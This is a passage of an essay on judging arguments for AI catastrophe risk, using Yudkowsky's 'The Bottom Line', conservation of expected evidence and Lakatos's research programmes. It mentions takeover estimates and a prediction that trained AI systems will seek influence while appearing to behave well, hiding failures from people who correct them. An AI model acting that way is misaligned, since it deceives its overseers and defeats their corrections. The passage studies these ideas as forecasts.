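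When an argument for AI risk is refuted, confidence in the conclusion should fall, whatever the field's history. The history is further evidence only about how well people in the field reason, which matters most to outsiders who cannot judge the arguments themselves. Someone who examines Christiano's argument and finds a flaw does not need to know why he made it. If they find no flaw, they have little reason to reject it just because other people once favored the fast-takeoff argument.

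### Who wrote the bottom line

Yudkowsky described a test for motivated reasoning in *The Bottom Line*, a blog post of September 2007. Two boxes are for sale, and one contains a diamond. A clever arguer works for whichever owner pays more, in this case the owner of box B. The arguer writes at the bottom of a page that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with every sign that supports this conclusion. However good those signs are, the conclusion depends on who paid, and would have been the same if the diamond had been in box A. A curious person who lists all the signs before writing a conclusion might use many of the same sentences, but that conclusion depends on the boxes.

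The order in which arguments were published therefore matters less than whether different evidence would have changed the conclusion. Garfinkel passes this test fairly clearly, since he doubted the jump and came down to an estimated risk of 1% or less. Christiano's confidence has also moved with the evidence. In 2014 he called his own scenario far from certain, in 2019 he expected people to avoid it, and by November 2026, after AI had begun to speed up AI research, he put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if developers hurry. Hanson's acquaintances seem to do worst on this test, if "just as serious" is an accurate report of their view.

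Yudkowsky is a harder case, because he became more pessimistic after deep learning succeeded, which he admits he did not foresee. That can be reasonable. Perhaps deep learning produces powerful systems whose goals nobody chooses, and is more dangerous than the methods he had expected. But a rule he explained in 2007, conservation of expected evidence, applies here. If one result would make you more confident, the opposite result has to make you less confident. Suppose somebody thinks catastrophe has a 50% chance and deep learning has a 20% chance of succeeding. If success would raise the chance of catastrophe to 60%, failure would have to lower it to 47.5%, since 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 47.5% = 50%. Anyone who became more worried because deep learning succeeded should therefore be able to say that they would have worried a little less if it had failed.

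In a 2025 discussion, Barnett distinguished what first makes people worry about AI from what makes them think catastrophe is likely. He imagined someone in the nineteenth century who gives AI a 5% chance of ending humanity on abstract grounds, and then someone who raises this to 95% after seeing deep learning. He thought the second person's concern would come mainly from deep learning, even though the abstract argument was older. An opponent answered that deep learning might have changed only how soon people expect powerful AI. If someone had always thought such an AI would have a 90% chance of killing everyone, and raised their estimate of the chance of its arriving soon from 6% to 95%, their estimate of the risk of an early catastrophe would rise from about 5% to 86% without any new argument about danger. Barnett replied that someone who had always expected powerful AI eventually should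 not become more afraid merely because time was passing. Both points are sound, so anyone who gives a high figure has to say whether it covers the next few years or all of the future.

*The Bottom Line* cannot show that an argument is false. Yudkowsky offered it to readers as a caution about their own thinking, and warned them not to use it against every conclusion they disliked. He pointed out that if the cleverest arguer in the world says the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime.

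### Progress and excuses

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos suggested a test that does not require knowing anyone's motives. In a 1970 essay, he described a research programme as a hard core of ideas that its supporters refuse to give up, surrounded by assumptions they are willing to change. He thought it normal to protect the core this way. A programme is progressive if the changes lead to new predictions and some of them come true. It is degenerating if the changes only explain away past failures.

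When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. In 1846 they found Neptune close to the predicted position. When Mercury also strayed, they supposed that there was another planet near the sun, which they named Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and Einstein later explained Mercury's orbit by replacing Newton's theory. In both cases astronomers kept their conclusion and changed their reasons, and only later observations showed whether the change was right.

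For AI, the hard core is the claim that systems far more capable than people, with goals nobody intended, will probably lead to catastrophe. The changeable assumptions concern how quickly such systems arrive, how many there are and how their goals go wrong. Christiano's assumptions, unlike the 2008 picture, implied that weaker but useful systems would come first and that AI would be mediocre at AI research before it was good at it. Both happened. His prediction that AI would transform the economy before it became extremely powerful has not come true so far. So the change on takeoff looks at least partly progressive.

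But Hanson, who thought the danger small, would have made most of the same predictions. Their success supports gradual progress, not catastrophe, so it gives the hard core little support. *What failure looks like* makes predictions more directly about the danger. It predicts that some trained systems will seek influence while appearing to behave well, and that as people correct the failures they notice, the remaining ones will become harder to see. Early examples of deceptive systems are some evidence for this, though Garfinkel would also expect clumsy attempts at deception if the methods tend to produce deceptive systems. It would be more revealing to see whether hidden failures become rarer or more common as systems improve and developers work on the problem.

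Yudkowsky's move from self-improvement to "capability gain" does less well on this test. The new term also covers more hardware and better training, so fewer kinds of progress could contradict it. Still, his forecasts about the mathematical olympiad and the lack of economic warning have held up better than Christiano's, though the olympiad was a single bet and sceptics of rapid change would also have expected little effect on the economy.

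Critics have trouble applying Lakatos's test if the field has no agreed statement of its case. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that there is "no standard argument to respond to". They chose Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the nearest thing to one, and objected that it offered vague theory and analogies instead of evidence. The complaint about the lack of a standard argument is reasonable when someone answers an objection to one argument by moving to another. It is less reasonable when different people have always made different arguments, and a critic can still hold each of them to what they wrote.

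Lakatos thought a programme's supporters could stay with it after it began to degenerate, since it might recover, provided they admitted its poor record. Yudkowsky partly made such an admission in 2021, when he told Ngo that he had missed the possibility of rapid progress without self-improvement, and that if he was wrong about other things, he might be wrong in similar ways.
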